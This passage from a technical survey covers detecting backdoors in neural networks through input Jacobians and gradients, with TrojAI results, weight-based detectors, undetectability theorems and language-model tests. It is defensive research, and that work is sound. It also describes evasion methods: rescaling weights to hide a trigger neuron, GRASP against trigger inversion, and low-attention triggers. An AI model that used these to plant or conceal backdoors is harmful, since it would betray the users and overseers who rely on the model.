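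The threshold unit from the earlier table shows how such a pull could arise. If x₄ is 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit's threshold of 0.9 is seven standard deviations away, so the noise almost never reaches it. With a standard deviation of 1, x₄ exceeds 0.9 about 24% of the time, and the unit adds about 7 to the target logit on average. Large noise can therefore turn on a unit that has no effect on any derivative at the clean image. This may be why Erichson and colleagues could locate a trigger with a gradient map, since they computed the gradients on noisy images.

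To turn the effect into a detector, they measure the share of noisy inputs for which the highest softmax probability exceeds 0.95. Plotting this share against the amount of noise gives what they call a titration curve. It rose steeply for backdoored models and slowly, if at all, for clean ones. The table gives the shares at one noise level per network, for triggers made of a 3-by-3 patch:

| Network and data | Standard deviation of the noise | Clean model | Backdoored models |
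|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 4 | 11.1% | 65.9–96.6% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.9% | 93.6–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 30 | 0.4% | 96.0–99.9% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.0% | 98.8–99.9% |
| PyramidNet, CIFAR-100 | 6 | 0.3% | 43.6–99.9% |

In another 15 models with a faint watermark as the trigger, the share was 100% for each. The test takes less than two seconds and needs no data, because pure noise works about as well as noisy images.

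Erichson and colleagues obtained this large separation by choosing each noise level after seeing where the curves of the clean and backdoored models differed most. A defender with one suspect model has no such pair of curves to compare. Each row also contains only one clean model. In a separate experiment, a clean ResNet's share rose with the noise early in training and became less sensitive to it later. A clean network whose training ended too soon could therefore resemble a backdoored one.

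### Filtering noisy input gradients

Chan and Ong had an easier task, because their defender has the training data and wants to find the poisoned images in it. Even so, the loss gradients of individual images were too noisy to reveal the trigger, so they combined the gradients of all the images labelled as the target class.

In a simple model, each gradient is random noise, plus a fixed signal if the image is poisoned. Let η be the variance of the noise per pixel value, s² the squared length of the signal, and q the share of images that are poisoned. The average of (gradient)(gradient)ᵀ then has one eigenvalue of qs² + η, in the direction of the signal, and all its other eigenvalues are η. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned images with 3,072 pixel values each, and that η = 1 and s² = 100. In the gradient of a single poisoned image, the squared length of the noise is about 3,072,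 some 30 times that of the signal. Over the whole class, though, the signal's eigenvalue is about 10, while noise alone would produce eigenvalues only up to about 3 in a sample of this size, so the top eigenvector recovers the signal's direction.

Chan and Ong project every gradient onto this eigenvector and divide the results into two clusters. They tested an 18-layer residual network on nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. In each pair, they added a trigger to 10% of one class's images and relabelled them as the other class. When the trigger was a faint overlay on the whole image, the method found 87–96% of the poisoned images and correctly identified at least 97.5% of the clean ones as clean. With a single-pixel trigger, the figures were 84–100% and at least 96.8%. The target class had the most distinct clusters in all 18 experiments.

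Poisoned images separated better when the loss used their original class as the label instead of the target class. The network is confident that these images belong to the target class, so using that label makes the gradient small.

In one control, they computed the top eigenvector from clean images alone, and it did not resemble the trigger, although the model's backdoor worked. Granziol found the trigger using clean data, but with different networks and triggers, and with the Hessian instead of the loss gradient, so the results don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that leakage depends heavily on the details of the attack and the training.

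More recent work on filtering poisoned data has also used gradients other than input gradients. *GradSentry* (2026), for example, filters fine-tuning data for language models using the gradient with respect to the output layer's weights, so its results aren't evidence about input derivatives.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

All of these detectors look for backdoor side effects that the attacker did not try to hide. An attacker who controls how a model is made can build it so that its gradients look normal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) how far such concealment can go under standard cryptographic assumptions.

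"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that an attacker can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Estimating derivatives from small changes in the outputs would therefore give the same results for both. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. It does not rule out detecting the backdoor by inspecting the weights.

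By another theorem, no efficient algorithm can tell whether a network has a backdoor, even given the complete network, including its weights, and the training data. This rules out detection by any statistic of J or the loss gradient that a defender can compute in reasonable time. The proof applies to networks with one hidden layer, where the hidden weights are random and only the output weights are trained. For cosine activations, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of post-quantum cryptography does. For ReLU activations, it assumes that detecting a faint sparse pattern in random data is hard.

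These theorems don't show that ordinary backdoored networks are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether a backdoor that is hidden from weight inspection could survive further training by gradient descent. They think that data poisoning, the usual attack, probably leaves detectable traces, since existing defences find them. They also analyse a defence that doesn't rely on detection, in which the model's outputs are averaged over copies of each input with random noise added. This neutralises a trigger that changes the input by much less than the noise does, but more noise makes the model less accurate.

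*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who can only poison training labels. For such an attack to work, the model has to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from clean ones during training. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could therefore repeat the training and learn the rule too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attacks using an easily learned secret rule worked, and the defender could reconstruct them. Both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be cryptographically hard to learn.

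Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It doesn't cover attackers who set the weights or choose the randomness used in training, and it requires labelled examples of triggered inputs, which a defender with only clean inputs doesn't have.

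## Classifiers trained on the Jacobians of many models

The single-model detectors look for a sign of a backdoor that their developers chose in advance, such as a class whose gradient maps highlight the same spot in every image. A meta-classifier instead learns from examples which derivatives distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. Its developers don't need a theory of how a backdoor affects derivatives, but the classifier can also learn differences between the two groups that the backdoors didn't cause.

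### From models to feature vectors

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect clean and backdoored models that do the same kind of task.
2. Compute each model's derivatives on a set of clean inputs.
3. Arrange the derivatives of each model into a list of features with a fixed format.
4. Train a classifier to predict from this list whether the model has a backdoor.
5. Test the classifier on models that played no part in the first four steps.

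The simplest choice in the third step is to flatten J by writing its rows one after another. For the image classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits, 100 clean images give about three million features per model. Keeping only the mean and standard deviation of each row would reduce this to 2,000.

Either number is large compared with the number of models, which is often in the low hundreds. A linear classifier with at least as many features as training models can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even when the features are random numbers. Perfect accuracy on the training models is therefore no evidence that the features are useful.

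Choosing the best features before training a classifier can still cause overfitting. With 60 clean and 60 backdoored models, the AUC of a feature unrelated to backdoors varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The best of 1,000 independent features of this kind will typically have an AUC of about 0.67 on these models and 0.5 on new ones. Choosing features and inputs is part of training, so it must not use the test models.

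Training on more example models improves accuracy, but slowly. Reese and colleagues report that the accuracy of one image detector, whose features described reconstructed triggers, rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of training models.

### Sealed tests in TrojAI

TrojAI, an IARPA programme that began in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026, tested many detectors on models that the detectors' developers had never seen. It assumed that an organisation receives a finished model from a supplier and knows little about how the supplier trained it.

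In most rounds, the organisers published a training set of models and kept the test and holdout sets on servers at NIST, the US standards agency. Competitors submitted programs, which the servers ran without a network connection. This prevented anyone from inspecting the test models by hand and leaking information about the triggers.

Competitors could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test scores. The organisers could check for this with the holdout set. In the February 2021 image round, they often found that submissions did better on the training models than on the test models. Results on the test set weren't much better than on the holdout set, so the competitors had apparently not fitted their detectors to the test models.

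The same organisers made the training and test models with the same methods, so a good score in such a test shows that a detector works on new models made that way, but not which difference between clean and backdoored models it uses.

### Agents that walk into lava

*Universal Trojan Signatures in Reinforcement Learning* (Acharya, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest example of a meta-classifier that uses input-output Jacobians. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. Each agent in the paper has one logit per action and also estimates the value of the current state, which is the reward it can expect from that state.

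In LavaWorld, the first of two TrojAI rounds, the agent starts in the top-left corner of a grid and must reach a green square in the bottom-right corner. A line of deadly lava with one safe gap crosses the grid. The agent observes the 7-by-7 block of squares in front of it, with three integers per square, so d is 147.

The trigger multiplies every number in the observation by a constant a and adds a constant b. During training, the organisers rewarded the backdoored agents for reaching the green square in normal episodes and for entering the lava when the trigger was present. A successfully backdoored agent therefore behaves normally until the trigger appears, and then walks into the lava.

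Acharya and colleagues compute the derivatives of the action logits and the value output with respect to the observation in a set of clean states. They flatten these Jacobians and add measurements of the entropy of the action probabilities, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ. The entropy is 0.80 for probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and 0.016 for 0.998, 0.001 and 0.001. Entropy adds information about the agent's confidence that the logit Jacobian lacks.

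The features go into a DeepSets network, whose output doesn't depend on the order of its inputs. It applies the same small network to each state's features, combines the results, for example by averaging, and passes them to a second network. The clean states have no natural order, so a classifier whose output depended on their order would have to learn from examples to ignore that order.

Reese and colleagues illustrate the saving with a function of three numbers that includes all terms up to products of two numbers. It has 13 coefficients in general but only 4 if the order of the numbers doesn't matter. With 100 numbers, the general function has 10,101 coefficients, and the one that ignores order still has 4. The saving matters because LavaWorld had only 238 training agents, while 100 states give 100 × 4 × 147 = 58,800 derivatives for an agent with three actions and one value output.

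The method relies on the idea that a backdoored agent has a distorted estimate of which states are good. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two agents' responses to the same scene near lava. In the clean agent, some observed features count against moving into the lava, while the backdoored agent has no such negative attributions. The example covers only one scene and one pair of agents, so it doesn't show how common the difference is.

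The derivatives differ even though both agents avoid lava in clean states. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let ℓ be 1 if there is lava ahead and 0 otherwise, and let t be the response, between 0 and 1, of the part of the network that detects the trigger. Suppose lava adds −4ℓ to the clean agent's logit for moving forward and −4ℓ + 8ℓt to the backdoored agent's.

When the trigger detector doesn't respond (t = 0), lava lowers both agents' logits by 4. When it responds fully (t = 1), lava raises the backdoored agent's logit by 4. The derivative of the logit with respect to ℓ is −4 for the clean agent and −4 + 8t for the backdoored one. If the detector responds slightly to ordinary observations, with t = 0.1, the backdoored agent's derivative is −3.2. The backdoored agent still avoids the lava, but its Jacobian differs measurably from the clean agent's.

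The derivative with respect to t is 8ℓ, which is zero unless there is lava ahead, so states next to lava are the most informative in this model. This fits Reese and colleagues' suggestion that methods for reconstructing triggers could help by finding more states in which the agent is close to failing. But if t is exactly zero and flat at every clean state, the two Jacobians are identical there, as in the earlier example of a unit that is off on clean inputs.

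The LavaWorld trigger also has an unusual connection to row means. It changes an observation x by (a − 1)x + b, so the first-order prediction for logit k is

change in logit k ≈ (a − 1) × (row k · x) + b × d × μₖ

The second term is the response to a uniform shift, which the row mean μₖ measures directly. The formula may be inaccurate for a large trigger, but LavaWorld would be a good place to test whether row means can replace the flattened Jacobian. Even if they can in LavaWorld, they might not for a trigger that occupies a few pixels.

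### Two sets of results for the same rounds

The second round, Randomized LavaWorld, scatters the lava squares at random. The trigger is a cross of five lava squares, a pattern that can also occur by chance. Once a backdoored agent has seen the cross, its training reward changes for the rest of the episode so that it earns a reward for entering one of those five squares.

Reese and colleagues report that the Jacobian method reached an AUC of 0.99 on LavaWorld and 0.98 on Randomized LavaWorld, the latter "without any tuning for the new environments". A results table in the same chapter gives an AUC of 1.00 for both rounds, and neither passage explains the difference. The table lists results by team (here SRI, the research institute where Acharya works) and not by method, so its figures may come from other SRI submissions. For the Jacobian method, 0.99 and 0.98 are therefore the safer figures.

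The second result is more informative than the first. Agents' files in Randomized LavaWorld average about 215 times the size of those in LavaWorld, and the trigger is completely different. Acharya and colleagues say their experiments included transfer to new environments and modified architectures, which suggests that the classifier learned something broader than the first round's trigger. The phrase "without any tuning" doesn't make it entirely clear whether they retrained the classifier on agents from the second round.

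The two rounds are still similar, since in both the agent must cross a grid with lava to reach a green square, and the backdoor makes lava attractive. A classifier could succeed by learning how an agent without a backdoor responds to lava, which would not help it detect a backdoor that affects something else.

Another limit is that derivatives with respect to the current observation would miss part of the effect of a trigger the agent has to remember. In Colorful Memory, a later TrojAI round, the agent sees an object in one room, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards a matching object. The trigger is a pattern of wall colours that is no longer visible when the agent reaches either end of the final passage. Measuring its full effect would also require derivatives with respect to earlier observations, computed through the network's memory.

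### Malware in PDF files and Android apps

Other TrojAI rounds used models that classify files as harmless or malicious. According to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2023), the training set for the PDF round had 120 models, half of them with a backdoor. Each model was a small network of two to seven layers that took as input 135 numbers about a document, such as its page count and number of JavaScript objects.

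A team at Boston University used attributions, which multiply each input number by the corresponding entry of the loss gradient:

attribution i = xᵢ × (derivative of the loss with respect to xᵢ)

Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on features from these maps, or from a variant called integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a reference input to the actual one. They report an AUC of up to 0.99 in the PDF round.

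Multiplying the derivative by the input solves one of the problems with tabular data, the choice of units. If a document has 20 pages and the derivative of the loss is 0.01 per page, the attribution is 0.2. Counting in tens of pages changes the input to 2 and the derivative to 0.1, which again gives 0.2. But an input of zero always has an attribution of zero. If a trigger works by adding JavaScript objects, documents without any will have an attribution of zero for that input, however large the derivative is. Integrated gradients have the same problem if the reference input is all zeros.

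How the organisers built the triggers may also have helped. They used a gradient-based explanation method to find the most important inputs of a clean model, and set 3 to 30 of them to very common or very rare values. They put these values into harmless training documents without changing the labels, so the network learned to associate the pattern with harmless files. The backdoor therefore used inputs to which such a network was already sensitive. An attacker who chose unimportant inputs might leave a weaker trace in the attributions, or a stronger one because the network would have to learn a new dependence. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

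The Boston team's scores were better at ranking models than at estimating probabilities. Ten teams in the PDF round had detectors that met a minimum standard. Among them, the Boston team's 17 qualifying submissions had the highest average AUC, 0.976, but also the worst average cross-entropy, 0.459. A user would have to calibrate such a detector's threshold on models of known status.

Gradients did less well in the Android round. The models classified apps from yes-or-no features, and the triggers could change only the permissions and hardware components that an app requests. While designing the round, the organisers tried several existing detectors on their models. The best was a "gradient classifier", with an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against an attack called Combined Greedy. The organisers don't specify whether the gradients were with respect to the inputs or the weights, so this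 is only indirect evidence about input derivatives.

A detector needs separate results for each type of attack, because an attacker who knew about the gap between the two figures would use Combined Greedy. When every attack is compared with the same clean models, the overall AUC is the average of the attacks' AUCs, weighted by how many backdoored models used each attack. If a third of the backdoored models had used Combined Greedy, the AUC on the others would have been about 0.995.

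### What else the classifier may have learned

Besides having hidden behaviour, backdoored models have trained on different data from clean ones, and their ordinary performance may be slightly worse. A meta-classifier can exploit either difference.

The organisers' analysis of successful detectors gives some reason to worry about ordinary performance. In three rounds, detectors were more accurate on models that did their ordinary task less well:

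| Round | Measure of ordinary performance | Detection accuracy, weaker models | Detection accuracy, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF malware | accuracy without the trigger, below or above 99.4% | 93.2% | 87.4% |
| Colorful Memory | average reward, below or above 0.915 | 94.9% | 85.4% |
| Safety Gymnasium (a driving task) | success rate, below or above 98.5% | 93.9% | 84.5% |

These averages are only suggestive, because the detectors used many kinds of features and the averages include both clean and backdoored models. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the detectors partly recognised damage from a clumsy attack. A simple baseline would be a meta-classifier that receives only each model's clean accuracy and average confidence. If its AUC were close to the Jacobian classifier's, the derivatives would have added little.

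The effect of different training data is harder to rule out. In LavaWorld, the backdoored agents trained on altered observations that the clean agents never saw. That difference alone might change their Jacobians, as data augmentation does in image classifiers. A good control would be a third group of agents that trained on the same altered observations but earned the normal rewards. These agents would have no backdoor, so a classifier that flagged them would be detecting the unusual training data.

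The same analysis gives mixed support to the theory of how backdoors affect derivatives. In the PDF round, detectors were right 92.1% of the time for triggers of fewer than 14 inputs and 87.3% for larger ones, which agrees with the first-order argument that a small trigger needs steeper slopes. Detectors were also less accurate on ReLU networks (84.1%) than on the others (93.0%), as one would expect if ReLU units can stay off on clean inputs. In the Android round, however, they were less accurate on networks with the smooth tanh activation (85.9%) than on the others (91.4%), so the activation function has no consistent effect across rounds.

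### Detectors on other rounds

A stricter test is to run a detector on models from a different production process. The organisers did this by running the detectors from each of three image-classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) on the models from all three.

Most of the good detectors did worse outside their own round. One team's December detectors did well on December models and poorly on the other two sets. SRI's February detectors did well on February models but not on the earlier ones. Some teams' detectors, however, worked more broadly with each round. For example, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's February submissions also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

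These were all image classifiers with planted triggers, so the change was much smaller than a move from images to text. The detectors used various methods, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using derivatives, but it shows that a high score in one sealed test is weak evidence about performance in the next.

SRI's experiments with weight gradients are another reason for caution. The team trained classifiers on histograms of weight gradients computed on inputs with candidate triggers. The AUC was 0.90 in an image-classification round and 0.91 in the PDF round, but close to chance, at 0.51, in an object-detection round. Reese and colleagues suggest that the candidate triggers may have failed to activate the real backdoors, or that the triggers in that round were too varied to leave a consistent pattern. Input derivatives on clean data avoid the first problem, but not the second.

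A classifier trained on flattened Jacobians also requires models with the same inputs and outputs, since otherwise the Jacobians have different formats. The two LavaWorld rounds have the same kind of grid observation, which made transfer between them possible. A classifier trained on them couldn't accept the Jacobian of a PDF classifier, whose 135 inputs mean something else. Row statistics have a format that fits more kinds of models, but the same values don't necessarily indicate a backdoor in each.

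### Natural trojans

Some clean models have weaknesses that work just like backdoors, although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans. For example, if nearly all the cows in a classifier's training photographs stand on grass, the classifier may learn to rely on the grass. Anyone who discovers this can use a patch of green as a trigger to change its predictions.

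Natural trojans are a problem for meta-classifiers because the training labels depend on how a model was made. A model with a natural trojan is labeled clean, so flagging it counts as a false positive, even if the model's owner would want to know about the weakness. Derivatives might be especially likely to cause these false positives. A shortcut such as grass affects the model's ordinary predictions, so the derivatives at those pixels should be large, whereas a planted trigger can be undetectable on clean inputs.

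Natural triggers caused many false positives in TrojAI. They were common in models without adversarial training, such as those in the August 2020 round. One team developed Ex-Ray, a filter that tests whether a suspected trigger only reflects an ordinary difference between two classes.

Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model classify cats as dogs. Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of hidden neurons that distinguishes real cats from real dogs. Swapping the activations of these neurons between the two classes must make the model classify cats as dogs and dogs as cats. Ex-Ray then finds the neurons that distinguish ordinary cats from cats with the patch. If the two sets overlap substantially, the patch probably exploits features that the model normally uses for dogs, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

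A Jacobian classifier outputs only a score, so another method is needed to find out whether an alarm was caused by a planted backdoor, a natural trojan or an unusual training recipe. Ex-Ray can't work from the score alone because it needs a candidate trigger. The false-alarm rate also depends on the clean models used for comparison, and models from elsewhere may have more natural trojans than TrojAI's, which were deliberately made robust.

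### Reading the weights instead

The main alternative to using derivatives is to train a meta-classifier on the model's weights, which requires no inputs. A team that included Erichson and Mahoney, who developed the noise test described earlier, computed simple statistics for each layer, such as the largest weight, the mean, the standard deviation, various norms and the singular values. It then trained standard classifiers on these statistics. Another method selected the most informative individual weights and used them as features in a linear classifier.

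| Round | Gradient-based classifier, AUC | Weight statistics, AUC | Linear classifier on weights, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| PDF malware | up to 0.99 | 0.99 | not reported |
| Android malware | 0.87 | 0.99 | not reported |

The comparison is rough because the methods may not have used exactly the same test models, and the Android gradient classifier was an organisers' baseline that no competitor refined. But the weights alone were enough to solve LavaWorld and the PDF round, so high scores there aren't evidence that derivatives add useful information beyond the weights. The strongest evidence for the Jacobian comes from Randomized LavaWorld, where it did better than both weight methods.

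Unlike J, a list of individual weights depends on the order of the hidden neurons. For small convolutional networks trained on MNIST from different random starting weights, the linear weight classifier had an AUC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights in each layer by size raised it to 0.87. The weight statistics also worked less well on larger models. Reese and colleagues attribute this to the size of the networks, since many small changes in a large network can add up to a strong backdoor. Weight methods do best when all the models are fine-tuned copies of one known original, because a defender can then examine only how each model's weights differ from the original's.

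On the other hand, weights can reveal a backdoor that is inactive on clean inputs. The extra neuron from the earlier example, which adds 1,000 × ReLU(x₄ − 3) to the first logit, doesn't affect J when x₄ is below 3, but its weight of 1,000 stands out in a network whose other weights are 1 or 2. An attacker can make the neuron less noticeable by multiplying its incoming weight and bias by 31.6 and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number. The network still computes the same function, but its largest weights are now 31.6, and the neuron's bias is about −95. Spreading the effect over many neurons would hide it further.

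A classifier that combines Jacobian features with weight statistics is a natural next step, since each method can miss what the other finds. It should be compared with a classifier that uses weight statistics alone on a new round, because detection in several of the existing rounds has almost no room to improve.

### Optimising an input for each class

*TRIGS* (Trojan Identification from Gradient-based Signatures, 2023) also trains a meta-classifier, but on optimised images rather than derivatives at fixed clean inputs. For each class, it changes an input step by step to make the model's output for that class as large as possible. The resulting images are the model's signature, and the meta-classifier learns to tell the signatures of backdoored models from those of clean ones.

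The difference matters because optimisation can move far from the clean data, into regions where the backdoor is active. In the example with the extra neuron, the derivative of the first logit with respect to x₄ is 0 at any clean input, but 1,000 as soon as x₄ exceeds 3. An optimisation that reaches this region will increase x₄ rapidly, and the final image will have an extreme value of x₄. Whether it gets there depends on the starting point. If it starts at x₄ = 1, the derivative is 0, so following the gradient doesn't change x₄.

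The two approaches can take about the same amount of computation. A hundred optimisation steps for each of ten classes take 1,000 backward passes, as do exact Jacobians at 100 images. But the passes for the Jacobians can all run at once, while each optimisation step depends on the result of the previous one.

TrojAI provides indirect evidence that optimisation is worthwhile. Competitors in TrojAI used trigger inversion, a related approach that searches for a small input change that causes a particular mistake. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially for larger models. In the February 2023 object-detection round, it had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.75 for weight statistics and 0.52 for the linear weight classifier.

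Attackers can also design backdoors to evade gradient-based trigger inversion. A team at Indiana University developed GRASP, an addition to existing attacks that alters how quickly the model's output changes around triggered inputs. Backdoors strengthened with GRASP evaded this kind of search and still worked.

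## Input derivatives in language models

Most of the networks discussed so far take continuous inputs, such as pixel brightnesses. A language model takes discrete tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first looks up each token's embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers learned in training. The rest of the network is a differentiable function of these numbers, so we can differentiate the logits with respect to them. With embeddings of this size, J has 4,096 columns for each token in the text and one row for each token in the vocabulary.

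A small step away from one token's embedding usually doesn't reach another's. Suppose embeddings have only two coordinates, with "good" at (1, 0.2), "great" at (1.1, 0.6) and "bad" at (0.8, −0.9), and the gradient of some logit at "good" is (0.5, 2). The first-order formula predicts that the logit rises by 0.85 if "great" replaces "good" and falls by 2.3 if "bad" does. Both predictions use the gradient at "good" for the full distance between embeddings, although the gradient may change over that distance, so it is safer to replace the word and run the model again.

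J also depends on the output position. A left-to-right model predicts a next token at every position using only the text up to that point, so each position's J has zeros for later tokens. Changing one word can change the derivatives for all the others. If the effect of interest appears several tokens into the reply, the usual solution is to hold the earlier reply tokens fixed, because picking a token is not differentiable. This leaves out any influence the input has by changing those tokens.

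Row means are much less meaningful for language models, because adding the same amount to every embedding coordinate doesn't correspond to any change in the text. In some models it also has no effect on the output. GPT-2, for example, subtracts the average of each token's activations before every attention and feed-forward layer, and again before computing the logits. A uniform shift of an embedding therefore cancels, and every row mean is exactly zero. Llama and Qwen models normalise without subtracting the average, so their row means can be nonzero, but they still depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. The norm of each token's derivatives is a more natural summary.

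### The size of J

For 100,000 logits, 1,000 tokens and 4,096 embedding dimensions, J has

100,000 × 1,000 × 4,096 ≈ 4.1 × 10¹¹

entries for one output position. At 32 bits each, they take up 1.6 terabytes. The Jacobians for all 1,000 output positions would need about 820 terabytes, even without storing the zeros for later tokens.

The Jacobian of the logits is partly redundant, because the logits are a fixed matrix times the last hidden state, which has only 4,096 numbers. Storing the Jacobian of that hidden state is enough. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, define their input-output Jacobian this way and note that computing it takes one backward pass per hidden dimension. That is 4,096 passes instead of 100,000, but the Jacobian still fills 67 gigabytes. *Chaos in reason* (2026) reports that a Jacobian between hidden states is too large to store for a whole text,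 and computes it one component at a time.

| Quantity, for one output position | Entries | Memory at 32 bits |
|---|---|---|
| All of J | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 terabytes |
| Jacobian of the last hidden state | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 67 gigabytes |
| One row of J | 4.1 million | 16 megabytes |
| J times a chosen direction | 100,000 | 0.4 megabytes |
| One gradient norm per token | 1,000 | 4 kilobytes |

The last three rows need only one pass each. Random directions can also estimate all the row norms at once, as they do for image classifiers.

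### Capacity from Jacobian-vector products

Shafran and Geva (2026) use such products in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* to find which changes inside a language model affect its output. They differentiate the logits with respect to a middle layer's activations instead of the embeddings, but the same calculation works for both.

For a direction v, one forward-mode pass gives Jv, the change in each logit per unit step. The capacity of v is the standard deviation of these changes, weighted by the model's probabilities:

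capacity² = Σₖ pₖ(cₖ − c̄)²

where c = Jv and c̄ = Σₖ pₖcₖ. In the running example with p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), brightening the top-left pixel changes the logits at rates of 2, 1 and 1, which gives a capacity of 0.46. Brightening both top pixels equally changes all three logits at the same rate, and the capacity is 0 because the softmax cancels a shared change. Capacity also depends on confidence. At p = (0.998, 0.001, 0.001), the top-left pixel's capacity falls to 0.045, although the loss gradient shrinks far more.

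To find the directions with the highest capacity, Shafran and Geva use the matrix G = Jᵀ(P − ppᵀ)J, which has the same form as the Hessian in the section on backdoors. To multiply G by a vector v without building G, they compute Jv with a forward-mode pass, multiply the result by P − ppᵀ, and then multiply by Jᵀ with a backward pass.

The experiments used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The predicted Kullback-Leibler divergence between the output probabilities before and after a step is half the squared capacity times the squared length of the step. The predictions closely followed the measured divergences for 64 random directions and a wide range of step lengths.

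Capacity was also highly concentrated. The median effective number of directions was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the activation's dimensions. The weighting by probabilities may explain part of this, because if only three next tokens are plausible, G has at most two significant directions regardless of J. Measuring the effective rank of J itself would separate the effect of the weighting from concentration in J.

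The useful directions varied a lot with the text. For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, Shafran and Geva computed the direction that most increased the probability of related words. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two texts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. When a direction from one text was used in another, it kept at most 40% of its alignment with the concept. Averaging J over many texts could therefore lose much of what J contains for each one.

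They aimed to steer models and did not test capacity as a detector. An unusually high capacity in some direction could in principle flag an input, but one would first need to know how much capacity varies between ordinary texts.

### Which tokens matter

A backward pass from one logit, or from any weighted sum of logits, gives a gradient for every token's embedding. The norm of each gradient measures how strongly that token can influence the chosen output. Liu and colleagues use these norms to explain the predictions of LLaMA 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3. In one example, a model's prediction that a person is liberal depended heavily on the word "Columbia".

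Using such norms as diagnostic features requires knowing whether they describe the model or the text. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, provide good evidence that the norms mostly describe the text. They split J into blocks, one for each pair of input and output positions, and add up the Frobenius norms of the blocks for each input token. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, they estimated a random subset of the blocks with random vectors. Across 16 models from six families, they used a substitute that takes less compute, the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token. After they removed the effect of position, each model's ranking of the tokens correlated with the consensus of the other models at 0.77 on average.

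Attention weights, which determine how much each position draws on every other one, give a similar ranking of tokens without derivatives. On 85 documents, the attention a token received in Qwen2.5-0.5B, scaled by the size of what it passed on, had an average correlation of 0.64 with the Jacobian measure. The correlation was 0.02 when the documents were mismatched. Any detector based on token gradients should therefore be compared with an attention baseline.

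Maiorca and colleagues also prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-token probabilities have similar Jacobian statistics. A careful backdoor attacker tries to keep the model's predictions on clean text unchanged, and to the extent that the models are smooth, this keeps the derivatives nearly unchanged too.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) computes a "detached" Jacobian, which differs from the matrix of ordinary derivatives because it treats parts of the nonlinear steps as constants. Multiplying it by the input embeddings reproduces the model's output almost exactly, but only for the text it was computed on. For x² at x = 3, the same method treats one factor as the constant 3, which gives a slope of 3, and 3 × 3 reproduces the output, 9. The ordinary derivative is 6, and only that predicts the effect of a small change in x.

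### Gradients and attention against triggers

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use embedding gradients to detect text that contains a backdoor trigger. Their method, X-GRAAD, looks for a single token that dominates both the gradient and the attention. It scores each text as follows:

1. Average the attention weights over all heads and layers, and add up the attention each token receives. Subtract the mean over tokens.
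2. Compute the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each token's embedding. Take its norm and divide by the mean norm.
3. Multiply the two numbers for each token, and use the largest product as the score of the text.

Suppose five tokens receive attention of 0.8, 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 and 2, and have gradient norms of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The fifth token's attention is 1 above the mean and its gradient norm is three times the mean, so the product is 3, which is the text's score. If total attention stayed the same but the fifth token received only 0.9, its attention would be below the mean and its product would be negative, however large its gradient. A trigger that works without attracting much attention could escape detection.

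X-GRAAD flags a text if its score is above a threshold, normally the 95th percentile of scores for clean texts. It then misspells the most suspicious tokens by changing or inserting a character or two, and runs the model again. The evaluation measures how often the attack still succeeds, so it tests detection and repair together and doesn't give an AUC.

The models are small encoders, which read a whole text and assign it to a class instead of writing a reply. BERT, the best known, has about 110 million parameters. The tasks were to classify film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2 and IMDb) and news stories by topic (AG's News). With two or four logits, these models are closer to the image classifiers in earlier sections than to a chatbot. Das and colleagues planted backdoors with three attacks, mainly using rare strings such as "cf" and "mn" as triggers. That makes nine combinations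 of attack and data set per model:

| Model | Attack success with X-GRAAD |
|---|---|
| BERT | 0% in all nine |
| DistilBERT | 0–9.0% |
| ALBERT | 0–20.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0–26.9% |
| DeBERTa | 2.1–48.5% |

The method's very good results on BERT don't carry over reliably even to other encoders. Attacks still succeeded 48.5% of the time in the worst case, DeBERTa on news stories. ONION, a simpler defence that removes words a separate language model finds improbable, cut this to 3.9%. ALBERT needed a lower threshold, at the 65th percentile, which by construction flags about a third of clean texts.

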